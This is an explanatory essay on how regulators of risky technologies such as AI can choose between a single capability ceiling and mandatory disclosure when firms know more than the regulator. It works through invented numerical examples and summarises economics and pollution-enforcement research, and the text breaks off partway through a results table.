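# Uniform capability thresholds or mandatory disclosure: choosing how to regulate risky technologies when firms know more than the regulator

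## What the regulator cannot see, and the two ways to respond

Regulators of dangerous technologies usually know less about a product than the firm that makes it. They can either set one technical limit for every firm or require firms to disclose what they know and fit the rule to each. A single limit costs little to administer but suits some firms badly. Disclosure can give a better fit, but someone has to build and staff the system, and firms have reasons to distort what they report. Economists have studied versions of this problem for decades in power supply, pollution and insurance, and lawmakers now face it with artificial intelligence (AI).

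Suppose that ten firms are each about to release a product that becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Five of them could release quite powerful versions at modest risk, but the same capability would be far more dangerous from the other five. The regulator can measure how capable each product is and knows that the firms split about half and half. It does not know which firms are the riskier ones, and it cannot find out by asking, because all ten will say they are safe. If it sets a limit for all ten that suits the safer firms, five dangerous products reach the market. If the limit suits the riskier firms, the public loses much of what the safer ones could have offered.

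### Cost and risk

Economists use the term *private information* for what a firm knows and the regulator does not. The two pieces that matter here are what safety would cost the firm and how much risk its product carries. A firm's combination of the two is its *type*.

Research on hidden cost grew out of the regulation of monopolies. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper to that year's economics prize, traces the modern approach to Baron and Myerson's *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), in which a regulator sets prices and subsidies for a firm without knowing its production costs. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole later modeled a firm's realized cost as its type, meaning the cost level it starts with, minus the manager's effort to reduce it. The regulator sees only the realized cost, so it can't tell whether a high cost comes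 from a difficult technology or a lazy manager. The same ambiguity arises with safety, since a product may be risky because the technology is hard to make safe or because the firm did not try very hard.

The standard model of hidden risk comes from the legal economist Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Each party in it can spend an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident, and each would do harm h if an accident happened. The best level of care for society minimizes

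x + p(x) × h,

so parties that could do more harm should take more care. Every party knows its own h. The regulator knows only how h varies across the whole group, and therefore has to set the same standard for everyone, which is too strict for some parties and too lax for others.

In Baron and Myerson's model, cost varies and there are no accidents; in Shavell's, harm varies and every party has the same technology of care. A regulator of a risky technology may face both problems at once, and it has good reasons to distinguish them, one being that the right rule depends on both. Two firms with equally dangerous products should not necessarily face the same limit if one can reduce risk at far lower cost. Lewis (1996), in *Protecting the environment when costs and benefits are privately known*, reviewed pollution control when the regulator lacks information about both costs and benefits, and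 found that even the textbook rule of cleaning up until the last unit costs as much as it is worth may no longer be best.

A firm pays for its own safety measures whatever the law provides, but the harm it does falls mostly on other people. Shavell gives two reasons why the firm may never pay for that harm: the victims might not sue, and the firm might not own enough to pay them. If an accident does harm h, the chance of a suit is q, and the firm's assets are y, the firm expects to pay q × min(h, y) instead of h. A hypothetical firm with $100 million in assets that could do $1 billion of harm, and that expects a suit half the time, would expect to pay $50 million. Firms left to themselves would therefore tend to release more capability than is good for everyone else. For the same reason, a firm's behavior can reveal a good deal about its costs but rather little about the harm it might do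 to others.

The regulator probably also needs to ask different questions about the two kinds of information. A firm that wants a lenient rule will exaggerate what safety costs and play down the risk. Invoices and payrolls can expose an inflated cost, but an estimate of risk often concerns accidents that have never happened. Magesan and Turner, two economists who study pollution policy, ask when a regulator would rather buy information about the social cost of pollution and when it would rather buy information about how profitable the firms are.

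How much a regulator can learn without disclosure varies a lot. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes an extreme case, the AI systems that developers use inside their own companies. Once a product is on the market, user reports, outside researchers and competitors provide information about it, whether or not its maker cooperates. An internal system produces no such information, so a regulator cannot establish on its own that the system exists, let alone what it can do. Whether a law covers the system may depend on its training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it), capabilities and uses, but the regulator may have no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

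The firm does not always have the missing facts either. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what AI vendors report to the governments that buy from them, found that vendors who build on another company's model often have no access to its training data or internals, even when an agency asks. A duty to disclose cannot make these vendors report information they do not have. Sometimes the regulator knows things that firms do not. Shavell extends his model to cover this by splitting harm into a part that only the firm knows and a part that only the regulator knows, such as a general hazard that firms underestimate.

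### Why asking is not enough

The problem of *adverse selection* arises when people or firms differ in ways the other side cannot see and each acts on what it alone knows. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), the classic account, concerns used cars. Sellers know how good their cars are and buyers do not, so good and bad cars fetch the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on sale gets worse, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw.

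In Akerlof's numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and any car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price of 1, only owners of cars below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. A lower price drives out the best remaining cars, and at every price the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than it costs. No cars are sold, even though every trade would have made both sides better off. Akerlof took the term "adverse selection" from insurance, where a higher premium drives away healthy customers and leaves the insurer with those who expect to claim.

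Like a used-car buyer, a regulator depends on what the other side knows. Suppose it announces that safer firms may release more capable products and then asks each firm which kind it is. A riskier firm gains by calling itself safer, since it gets the looser rule and outsiders bear most of the added danger. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) analyzes AI rules on the premise that the regulator cannot see a provider's type and that a provider asked directly may misreport it to get a better outcome. If every firm gives the same answer, the regulator learns nothing from it. A regulator who realizes this will ignore the reports and treat all ten firms alike, and the safer firms, like the seller of a good used car, cannot prove their quality just by asserting it.

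In Akerlof's market the good cars leave, but under a common rule the safer firms may well stay, operating at a capability below what their products warrant, while riskier firms operate above what theirs warrant. If the rule is strict enough, some safer firms may leave too. Singh and colleagues therefore give the regulator two aims, to keep non-compliant providers out and compliant ones in. A regulator who has only the firms' own claims to rely on can usually achieve one of these by giving up some of the other.

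Baron and Myerson made the firm's prices and subsidies depend on its own report of its costs, and chose them to account for its incentive to misreport. So disclosure can work under adverse selection, but only if the regulator considers how much the firm would earn from each possible report.

### One limit, or a rule for each firm

A *capability threshold* is a level of technical ability at which a legal consequence begins. The regulator may test this ability directly or use a proxy such as training compute. Under the first regime, the uniform threshold, that level is the same for every firm, and the regulator needs to know only how capable each firm's product is.

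The second regime starts from *mandatory disclosure*, a legal duty to give the regulator or the public specified information about cost or risk. This duty does not change any firm's limit by itself. The regulator still has to learn each firm's type from the reports, check it, and then give safer firms looser limits and riskier firms tighter ones.

A threshold can be either a *ceiling*, which no firm may exceed, or a *trigger*, above which duties such as reporting begin while the activity stays legal. American law sets a ceiling of 100 parts per million on lead in the accessible parts of children's products. It also sets a trigger of $250 billion in assets for banks. A bank that reaches it comes under closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve but does not have to shrink. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives both examples, but it defines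 a threshold as a rule that puts whoever passes it under more scrutiny, which does not really fit the lead limit.

An industry can use both responses. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in British nuclear safety, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

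Most actual AI thresholds are triggers for further duties, including the European Union's line at 10<sup>25</sup> training operations and the capability levels in developers' own safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) relays the objection that a capability threshold does not by itself keep a system under control, which requires a separate safe operating limit. If a trigger requires safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build, it works as a ceiling until somebody learns how.

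The distinction matters because a misplaced ceiling blocks good products or lets bad ones through, whereas a misplaced trigger mostly makes the wrong firms file paperwork or misses the firms that should. A trigger can also be part of a disclosure system, since it can determine which firms must report, so the real alternative to disclosure is the uniform ceiling.

The regulator could instead limit risk directly and let each firm go as far as it safely can. Koessler and colleagues consider such risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They add that a risk limit may tempt firms to produce artificially low estimates, which is the same misreporting problem. A common risk limit would also not account for differences between firms in the cost of safety.

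### Who reads the disclosure

Firms can be required to disclose information to the public or only to the regulator. To fit a rule to each firm, only the regulator needs to know the firm's type. But Bommasani and colleagues often favor publication because citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice technological harms first, while governments have few people to look for them. More readers may also catch more false statements.

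But competitors also read public filings. Vendors in *Disclosure or Marketing?* repeatedly raised two obstacles to disclosure, one of which was the sensitivity of their information in a competitive market. Bommasani and colleagues suggest publishing facts that competitors already know, which does the firm little harm, and giving commercial secrets to the government, provided it keeps them secure. For reports of AI incidents, they mention a middle option in which the agency keeps the reports confidential and shares anonymized findings with other developers. For cost and risk data, confidentiality seems the natural starting point because a firm that fears its competitors has one more reason to say little, although it prevents outsiders from checking the regulator's work.

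### Ten firms in numbers

We can now assign figures to the ten firms from the beginning. The figures are invented and kept simple so that the arithmetic is easy to follow. A higher capability number means a more powerful and more dangerous product.

| Type | Number of firms | Best level for society | Level the firm would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 5 | 8 | above 8 |
| Riskier | 5 | 4 | above 8 |

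The best level already takes in both cost and risk. It is the point at which a little more capability would add as much in expected harm and safety spending as it would bring in benefits. Missing it in either direction is a loss: too high and the product does too much harm, too low and people go without something worth having. If a firm's release misses its best level by d, society loses

5 × d²

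in millions of dollars per release. A miss of 1 costs $5 million and a miss of 3 costs $45 million, so big misses hurt much more than small ones.

Each firm knows its own type. The regulator knows everything in the table and the formula for the loss, and can measure the capability of every release, but cannot tell which row describes which firm. These assumptions give the regulator a lot of information. Guo and Shmaya (2025) study monopoly regulation without assuming that the regulator can assign probabilities to the firm's possible types, and look for a policy that works fairly well in all circumstances. A regulator new to a technology may be closer to that position than to the one assumed here.

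To choose between the regimes, the regulator first has to work out how much the best single ceiling loses, because no disclosure system can recover more than that. If the loss is large, the regulator then has to ask whether safer firms would disclose voluntarily, which might make a legal duty unnecessary. If they would not, it has to consider whether compelled reports would be true and what would make them so. It also has to count the cost of setting up the system and of preparing, checking and using each report. Finally, it has to estimate how many releases it would take for better-fitting rules to save more than the system's total cost.

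## Setting the best single limit and measuring what it loses

A regulator who must give all ten firms the same ceiling can still choose the best one. Every firm in the example would go above 8 if left alone, so with a ceiling of 8 or less, each releases exactly at the ceiling. The loss on each release then depends only on how far the ceiling is from that firm's best level.

Write c for the ceiling, b for a firm's best level and m for the average of the best levels. The average loss per release is 5 times the average of (c − b)². The distance c − b is the sum of c − m, which is the same for every firm, and m − b, which averages to zero across firms. After squaring and averaging, the cross-term drops out, leaving

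average loss = 5 × (c − m)² + 5 × (variance of b).

The ceiling affects only the first term, which the regulator can make zero by setting the ceiling at the average best level. The second term is the *uniformity loss*, the social value lost because one rule applies to firms that ought to face different ones.

In the invented example, the average best level is 6. Each firm's best level is 2 above or below that, so the variance is 4 and the uniformity loss is $20 million per release.

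| Ceiling | Loss per safer firm ($ million) | Loss per riskier firm ($ million) | Average loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| 5 | 45 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 7 | 5 | 45 | 25 |
| 8 | 0 | 80 | 40 |

If each firm makes one release, the best ceiling loses $200 million in total. Half of that is capability the safer firms could have offered, and half is excess danger from the riskier ones. With no ceiling, the riskier firms would miss their best level by more than 4, so the average loss per release would be above $40 million. The best ceiling therefore prevents more than half of the loss, and a perfect disclosure system could save at most another $20 million per release, before its own costs.

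The formula assigns the same loss to going too high as to stopping short by the same amount. If going too high did more damage, the best ceiling would lie below the average. In the extreme case, the regulator might decide that riskier firms must never pass 4, perhaps because an accident beyond that point would be irreversible. The ceiling would then have to be 4, and safer firms would lose $80 million per release while riskier firms lost nothing. The average loss would be $40 million, which doubles what disclosure could be worth.

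### How much the mix of firms matters

Suppose that a share p of the firms are safer. The average best level is then 4 + 4p, the variance is 16 × p × (1 − p), and the uniformity loss in millions of dollars is

80 × p × (1 − p).

The average loss from a single ceiling is largest when the firms split evenly between safer and riskier. At p = 0.1, the best ceiling is 4.4 and the average loss is only $7.2 million per release. Under that ceiling a safer firm still loses $64.8 million, against $0.8 million for a riskier one, so the rare safer firm has a strong complaint even though society loses little. If riskier firms must never pass 4, the average loss is 80 × p, or $8 million at p = 0.1, so an absolute prohibition on passing 4 costs little more than the best ceiling when safer firms are rare.

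The distance between the types affects the loss more than their shares do, because the loss grows with the square of that distance. If the best levels were 5 and 7 instead of 4 and 8, the loss with an even split would fall from $20 million to $5 million.

The calculation assumes that the regulator knows p. A regulator with no idea of the mix of firms might reasonably choose a ceiling of 6, which misses every firm's best level by exactly 2 and so loses $20 million per release whatever the mix. Any other ceiling could lose more. If one firm in ten is safer, though, a ceiling of 6 loses an average of $12.8 million more per release than a ceiling of 4.4.

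### The practical case for one limit

A single limit works well mainly when firms are similar, but it has advantages that the loss formula leaves out. It needs only one measurement per product. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, cites Glaeser and Shleifer's argument that quantity limits make violations easier to detect and so make enforcement cheaper. One of Kang's examples is the American law that caps how much pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine, a person may buy in a month. A pharmacist can apply it by adding up purchases, without judging the buyer's intent.

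A regulator can also act quickly, since a rough estimate of the average best level is enough to set an initial ceiling. In the example, setting the ceiling one unit too high or too low adds only $5 million to the loss. Waiting for every firm to report might well cost more if products are already reaching the market.

The benefit of equal treatment is harder to measure. Under a single limit, firms with equally capable products face the same law, and officials have no favors to hand out. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary of a field experiment on pollution inspections, explains that standard rules keep officials from following their personal goals, but flexibility helps when they lack the staff to pursue every violator. A firm that could win a looser limit for itself would have much to gain from an official's goodwill, but under a common limit it can only lobby to raise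 the limit for everyone, including its competitors.

### When a ceiling beats a charge

A regulator could also put a price on capability and let each firm decide how far to go. Weitzman's classic 1974 comparison considers a regulator who is unsure of an activity's costs and benefits and must fix either its price or its quantity. The better choice depends on how steeply marginal harm rises with quantity, compared with how steeply the marginal cost of cutting back rises. If each further unit does much more harm than the last, even a small error in quantity can do serious damage, so the regulator should fix the quantity. If each further unit does about the same harm but the marginal cost of cutting back rises steeply, a price is safer, because firms can cut back less when doing so proves expensive.

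Weitzman allowed only simple instruments. Kaplow and Shavell later objected that a charge whose rate varies with quantity can do better than a quantity limit. Kang lets the regulator use any such charge but gives it less information. In his model, people or firms differ in how much of something they want and in how much harm each unit does. The regulator knows how demand varies among them and the average harm per unit, but not whether those who want the most also do the most harm. It judges each policy by how it would perform in the worst case consistent with what it knows.

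The best policy is then a plain ceiling, with no charge or other intervention below it. Suppose one firm releases 1 unit and another releases 9, and harm per unit averages $10 million across the two firms. If both firms are average, total harm is $100 million. If the larger firm does all the harm, at $20 million per unit, the total is $180 million. Restricting the smaller firm would not reduce that second total, which depends only on the largest quantity. A ceiling reduces the largest quantity and leaves other firms alone. Kang's best ceiling is set where tightening it further would cost the restricted firms as much as the reduction in worst-case harm is worth.

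The best policy can change if the regulator knows the direction of selection, meaning whether those with the strongest demand tend to do more or less harm per unit. If they tend to do more, the ceiling remains best. If they tend to do less, the regulator can rule out the case where harm is concentrated among them, and the worst remaining possibility is that harm and demand are unrelated. A uniform tax equal to the average harm per unit is then best.

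Either pattern is plausible for a risky technology. Firms that skimp on safety may be the keenest to release powerful products, which favors a ceiling. But firms that have invested heavily in safety may have the most to gain from a release, which favors a tax. In the ten-firm example both types would go above 8, but the example doesn't specify which would go further. A regulator might learn which pattern holds by surveying the industry, without finding out any individual firm's type, and that could be enough to change whether a ceiling or a tax is the better choice.

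Kang's result assumes that each party's harm is constant per unit, whereas the harm from a more capable product probably accelerates as capability rises. It also assumes that the regulator cannot check what firms say about their harm. Unchecked reports are as useless here as in the ten-firm example, where every firm would call itself safe. The result doesn't cover a regulator that can verify those reports.

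### A hard stop for a developer who is still learning

In Kang's model the firm may already know how harmful its product is, but developers of a new technology often find out only as they build it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a single developer who raises a technology to higher levels, which for AI could mean more training compute. Nobody can undo the development. Along the way the developer privately learns whether the technology is beneficial or harmful, and at any given degree of optimism it wants to go at least as far as the regulator would. The regulator can tax or subsidize each level as it likes, but has no idea what the developer will learn or how fast.

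The policy with the best worst-case guarantee charges the developer a fixed fee to take part, sets a hard quota on development, and adds no further tax as development proceeds. The quota is the level of development that maximizes the combined payoff of regulator and developer, given what both believed at the start. The fee equals what the developer expects to gain by developing up to the quota.

Below the quota, the developer pays no extra charge that would distort its response to bad news. If it becomes pessimistic enough to stop, the more cautious regulator would want it to stop too. A decision to continue is much weaker evidence that the regulator would agree, because the developer may need less confidence in the technology's safety than the regulator does. Suppose the developer gains a fixed amount per level if the technology is safe and loses the same amount if it is not. It would then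 be willing to continue indefinitely if it were 51 percent confident that the technology is safe. If the regulator's loss in the bad case grows with the square of the level, the possible loss from letting the developer do so has no upper bound.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also derive the worst kind of learning without a quota. No bad news arrives for a while, which makes the developer just confident enough to continue. They consider this pattern natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic or a market crash. A tax proportional to the level reached does not solve the problem, but one that rises steeply enough can, and a quota is the limiting case of such a tax.

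When the regulator also learns, the best policy adjusts the quota as the regulator's own beliefs change, not according to the developer's stated confidence. A regulator may therefore loosen a limit in response to evidence it can check, but should not do so on assurances alone.

This is a strong argument for a hard stop, but it does not show that every firm should stop at the same place. The model has only one developer, so it has no uniformity loss. If there were a safer and a riskier developer and the regulator could tell them apart, the same reasoning would generally give each its own quota. Koh and Sanguanmoo's policy also uses a fee, which many regulators have no power to charge. However, theorists have found that a cap can be the best rule even without payments.

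### What tailoring has been worth in California

The theory does not determine how large the loss from uniformity is in practice. Kang (a different Kang) and Silveira (2021) come closest to measuring it in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, using California's sewage treatment plants. They collected the state's recorded water-quality violations from 2000 to 2014 and the resulting fines, and analyzed 228 plants. Regional water boards have considerable discretion in setting fines, so two plants can pay different amounts for similar violations.

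The model is one of adverse selection. Each plant knows its compliance cost in a given quarter, but the board knows only how these costs are distributed among plants with the same visible features, such as size, age and location. The board sets each plant's schedule of fines to minimize the sum of compliance costs, harm from violations and the cost of imposing fines.

Kang and Silveira estimated the hidden costs using a change in the mid-2000s, when a new computer system and a statewide enforcement office made it easier to penalize violators. The average fine per violation rose from $2,249 to $2,624, and violations per plant per quarter fell from 1.39 to 1.10. How much plants cleaned up in response to tougher fines indicates how expensive cleaning up was for them.

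Kang and Silveira then simulated a policy that applied the best common schedule of fines to every plant. Violations fell by 6 percent on average and fines rose by about 1 percent, but the costs the boards were trying to minimize went up slightly.

| Cost per plant per quarter | Tailored fines | One schedule for all |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | $2,539 | $2,783 |
| Harm from violations, as the board values it | $4,735 | $4,506 |
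| Enforcement | $1,817 | $1,955 |
| Total | $9,091 | $9,244 |

The total increase is under 2 percent. In a separate calculation, a fairly crude tailored schedule reduced violations by the same 6 percent as the uniform schedule, with fines 2.5 percent lower. The uniform schedule also changes which plants pollute more. Large plants that the federal environmental agency classes as major were about 40 percentage points more likely than others to violate more under it. Plants that pose a high threat to water quality also seemed more likely to do so, but that estimate is imprecise.

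The model assumes that the boards were already minimizing these costs, so taking away their discretion could only raise the total. Only the size of the increase is informative, and the 2 percent doesn't measure the loss from uniformity in general. A uniform ceiling would probably lose more, because the simulation made only the punishment uniform. It left in place the pollution limits in California's permits, which already differ between plants according to the available technology and the condition of the receiving water.

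The study also provides little evidence on the value of requiring disclosure, because the simulated uniform policy kept the requirement that plants report their own discharges. Those reports were the source of 95 percent of recorded violations. The uniform policy stopped the boards from using visible differences between plants, but each plant's exact compliance cost stayed hidden under both policies.

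A second simulation is more relevant to the problem of private information. Under the estimated schedules, the fine per violation rises with the number of violations, so a plant with high compliance costs tends to face a steeper penalty than one that lapses occasionally. Kang and Silveira replaced this with a flat rate per violation, which could still differ between plants. Fines then had to rise by 10 percent to keep violations at the same level. Varying the penalty with a plant's conduct therefore seems to have helped more than varying it with the plant's visible features.

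Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer found a much larger effect of this kind in American air-pollution enforcement, where repeat offenders face high fines and a special designation. They estimated that ending this escalation would raise pollution damages by 164 percent if fines stayed the same, or require 519 percent more in fines to hold damages constant. But the regulator can use a firm's record only after the firm has polluted, which is a serious drawback when the first accident could be a catastrophe.

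Discretion had drawbacks in California too. The boards acted as if a violation did 47 percent more harm in a richer county than in a poorer one. Kang and Silveira think this reflects local preferences, but residents of poorer counties might reasonably prefer a common rule. To estimate the largest share of violations that corrupt or indifferent officials could explain, they also simulated a very strict regulator for all plants. Violations fell by half, so such officials could explain at most about half of them, but Kang and Silveira warn that this bound rests on extreme assumptions.

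### What targeting was worth in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested discretion more directly, through an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules required. According to J-PAL, the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to extra inspections and the other 479 to a comparison group. Plants in the first group could expect one inspection early in the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. Officials could not choose which of these plants received the extra visits.

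Inspections roughly doubled, but compliance improved only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own visits, which led Duflo and colleagues to suspect that the random visits were poorly targeted. They built a model in which the regulator receives a rough signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. In the estimated model, half of the plants receive less than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest may receive ten. Inspections assigned by the regulator produced three times as much abatement as the same number assigned at random.

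This experiment held emissions standards constant and varied only the inspectors' attention. The threefold difference therefore measures what targeted enforcement adds to a uniform limit, and a regulator with a single ceiling could get that benefit without giving any firm its own rule. The experiment compared targeted visits with random ones, which are probably a worse alternative than a sensible fixed formula.

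The more relevant finding for disclosure is that the regulator achieved all this with poor information about which plants polluted. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. So even rough information about individual firms can be valuable, but the experiment did not involve asking firms for it and does not show how honestly they would have answered.

### Limits that backfire

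A ceiling that is too strict can do more harm than no ceiling. In the ten-firm example, a ceiling of 2 causes an average loss of $100 million per release. Without a ceiling, the average loss would reach that amount only if firms went beyond 10.

Lax rules can also backfire if they fall on the wrong party. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that develop an AI product in sequence. A generalist builds a general-purpose model and chooses how safe to make it. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can add more safety. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, and the two share revenue that grows with the final level of safety. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety, so a rule that is "too low" in this model is too lenient.

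In the simplest numerical case, with revenue shared equally, each company contributes 0.25 without regulation and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, the product becomes slightly less safe, even though it already exceeded that level. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it stops investing in safety. The specialist then contributes the whole 0.49 and goes no further.

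The drop can be larger. With the same numbers, the model's formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. A minimum of 0.38 lowers it to 0.38, almost a quarter below the unregulated level. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of this simple game where both companies receive part of the revenue, some weak rule aimed only at the specialist will backfire.

Regulating both companies can have the opposite effect. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company's payoff rises by a third, from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both would have liked to invest this much, but neither could trust the other to do so without a rule that required it.

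The backfiring depends on the generalist voluntarily spending money on safety, which it does in the model because safer products earn more. If the harm falls on outsiders, and customers do not pay for safety, the generalist may be making little voluntary effort that regulation could reduce. The model also concerns a minimum for safety, not a maximum for capability. Still, a capability ceiling that applies only to companies that deploy an AI model could plausibly weaken its developer's restraint in the same way.

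### When the measurement is wrong

The ten-firm example assumes that the regulator measures capability exactly. Real tests can miss abilities or exaggerate them, and a proxy such as training compute becomes a less accurate measure of capability as methods improve. With a ceiling of 6, a product with a true level of 5.5 may test at 6.5 and stay off the market, and a product with a true level of 6.5 may test at 5.5 and pass.

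Firms that want as much capability as the law permits will build until the test reads 6, so their true capability will differ from 6 by the test's error. If the errors average zero and are unrelated to a firm's type, they raise the average loss per release by $5 million times their variance. Errors with a standard deviation of 1 raise it from $20 million to $25 million, and a standard deviation of 2 doubles it to $40 million. A test that reads 1 too low for every firm also adds $5 million, but a regulator that knows about the bias can correct for it by lowering the ceiling.

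Errors that differ between riskier and safer firms can do far more damage. Suppose the test understates the capability of riskier firms by 1 and overstates that of safer firms by 1, perhaps because riskier firms work harder to hide what their products can do. Riskier firms then release at a true level of 7 and safer ones at 5. Every firm misses its best level by 3, and the average loss rises to $45 million. If the errors were reversed, every firm would miss by only 1 and the loss would fall to $5 million.

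Individual limits would not remove the random errors, because a firm with its own ceiling of 4 or 8 would still have to pass the same imperfect test. With a typical error of 1, the loss would be $25 million under the common ceiling and $5 million under perfectly fitted ones. The difference is still $20 million, so random error alone is no reason to prefer one regime to the other. Errors related to a firm's type can be a reason, because correcting them requires some of the information about individual firms that a uniform limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

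## Deciding whether disclosure has to be mandatory

In the ten-firm example, knowing each firm's type could save up to $20 million per release, but the regulator may not need a law to find out. Safer firms want the regulator to know they are safer. If they can prove it, they might disclose it voluntarily, and the regulator could then infer that the remaining firms are riskier.

Economists call this process unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Sellers in the used-car market could only assert that their cars were good, but a firm in an unravelling model can prove whatever it discloses, though it may also stay silent. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) surveys models of this kind, known as persuasion games.

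Suppose four firms sell products that differ only in safety (these figures are invented too). If customers could tell the products apart, they would value them at $80, $60, $40 and $20, allowing for the risk to themselves. They can't, so they pay the average of $50 for each. The firm with the safest product can get $80 by publishing its test results. The other three products are then worth $40 on average, so the next firm discloses and gets $60. That leaves an average of $30, so the firm with the $40 product discloses too. The last firm may say nothing, but customers can work out that its product is the least safe and pay only $20.

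A legal duty to disclose would add nothing here. But this holds only if disclosure is free, every firm knows how safe its product is, and customers understand both what firms disclose and what it means when a firm discloses nothing. The risk must also fall on those customers.

### When disclosure is costly

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure, such as an auditor's fee or the damage done when competitors read the results. If this cost is $15 in the four-firm example, the two safest firms still disclose and are left with $65 and $45. The firm with the $40 product would be left with $25, which is less than the $30 it gets by staying silent alongside the worst firm, so unravelling stops after two firms.

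A smaller cost might not stop it at all. If disclosing costs $5, the third firm would keep $35 by disclosing, so it discloses and the worst firm is again exposed. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that this can happen in much more general models, especially if extremely bad outcomes are fairly common. Silence then looks so bad that firms will pay a moderate cost to avoid it.

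The number of firms that disclose also depends on how customers interpret silence. If disclosure costs $15 and customers assume a silent firm's product is worth $20, the third firm would rather disclose and keep $25. So there are two stable sets of beliefs, one with two firms disclosing and one with three. Bertomeu and colleagues select the outcome in which silent firms get the higher price, because those firms could credibly ask the market to interpret their silence that way. Under that choice, a higher disclosure cost never increases disclosure. At a cost of $25, only the safest of the four firms would disclose.

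*Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models a firm that pays to release verified information, which investors receive with noise. A mediocre firm that discloses can therefore pass for a somewhat better one, which makes disclosure more attractive. If the disclosure cost and the noise each equal one standard deviation of firm value, every firm discloses.

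Above a critical disclosure cost, the model has two equilibria. In the one with more disclosure, only firms with terrible news stay silent, and a higher cost *raises* disclosure. This happens because, in equilibrium, the weakest firm that discloses must gain exactly what disclosure costs it. If the cost rises, the gain must rise too, which happens only if silence implies even worse news. That requires more firms to disclose.

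A regulator probably shouldn't count on this, because the result compares two equilibria without describing how a market would get from one to the other. If the cost rose while investors' beliefs stayed the same, the weakest disclosing firm would stop disclosing. Silence would then look slightly less bad to investors, more firms would follow, and the market would drift toward the equilibrium with less disclosure, which is also the one firms prefer.

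The paper on random costs also provides some evidence on how large these obstacles are. Bertomeu and colleagues let the cost vary from firm to firm, with investors unable to see it, and fitted the model to 19,060 yearly observations of whether companies forecast their earnings. Companies published a lot of bad news, which a single fixed cost cannot explain. The estimated cost has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 4.0, both measured in standard deviations of earnings surprises. Since the model assumes a normal distribution, these figures imply that the cost was negative in about a third of cases, meaning that the company had some other reason to disclose. The estimates depend on the cost being unrelated to the news. If they are roughly right, investors can learn rather little from a company's silence, because it could reflect either bad news or a high cost.

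### When the firm may have nothing to disclose

Dye (1985) showed that unravelling can fail even when disclosure is free, if some firms have no information and cannot prove it. If four untested firms, with products worth $50 on average, are added to the example, the firms with the $80 and $60 products still disclose. The silent group now consists of the $40 product, the $20 product and the four untested ones. Their average value is about $43, so the firms with the $40 and $20 products do better by hiding among the untested firms.

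This seems a serious problem for a new technology. Nobody expects every developer to have measured every danger, so "we have not looked into it" is a believable excuse. A regulator may find it easier than a customer would to check whether the excuse is true, because it can demand documents and question staff under oath.

### How well people read disclosures

Suppose customers infer nothing from a firm's silence and keep paying $50 for any product without test results. The two safest firms disclose, and the two most dangerous ones sell at $50, far more than their products are worth. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, review evidence that something similar happens in practice. When nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of healthier foods tend to disclose and makers of less healthy ones often do not. Mandatory labels revealed the bad attributes and shifted demand.

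Erlei and colleagues also ran an experiment on how well people use disclosures about AI. They recruited 330 people online, who each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could rely on their own judgment or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were meant to be right 90 percent of the time and bad ones ("lemons") only 15 percent. Participants earned 30 coins, worth about 10 cents, for each correct answer.

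The pool contained three, six or nine lemons. Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy label for each. Every good system had a high-accuracy label, but so did a third of the lemons, as might happen with a product that does well on a benchmark and badly in use. Each combination of lemon count and information level had 50 participants. Another 30 people faced nine lemons with full disclosure, which added a rating of each system's training data and so identified the one good system with certainty.

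Erlei and colleagues compared these choices with those of a risk-neutral person who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, knows how common lemons are, and would be right 55 percent of the time without help.

| Lemons in the pool of ten | Chance that a system with a high-accuracy label is good | Best choice without labels | Best choice with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
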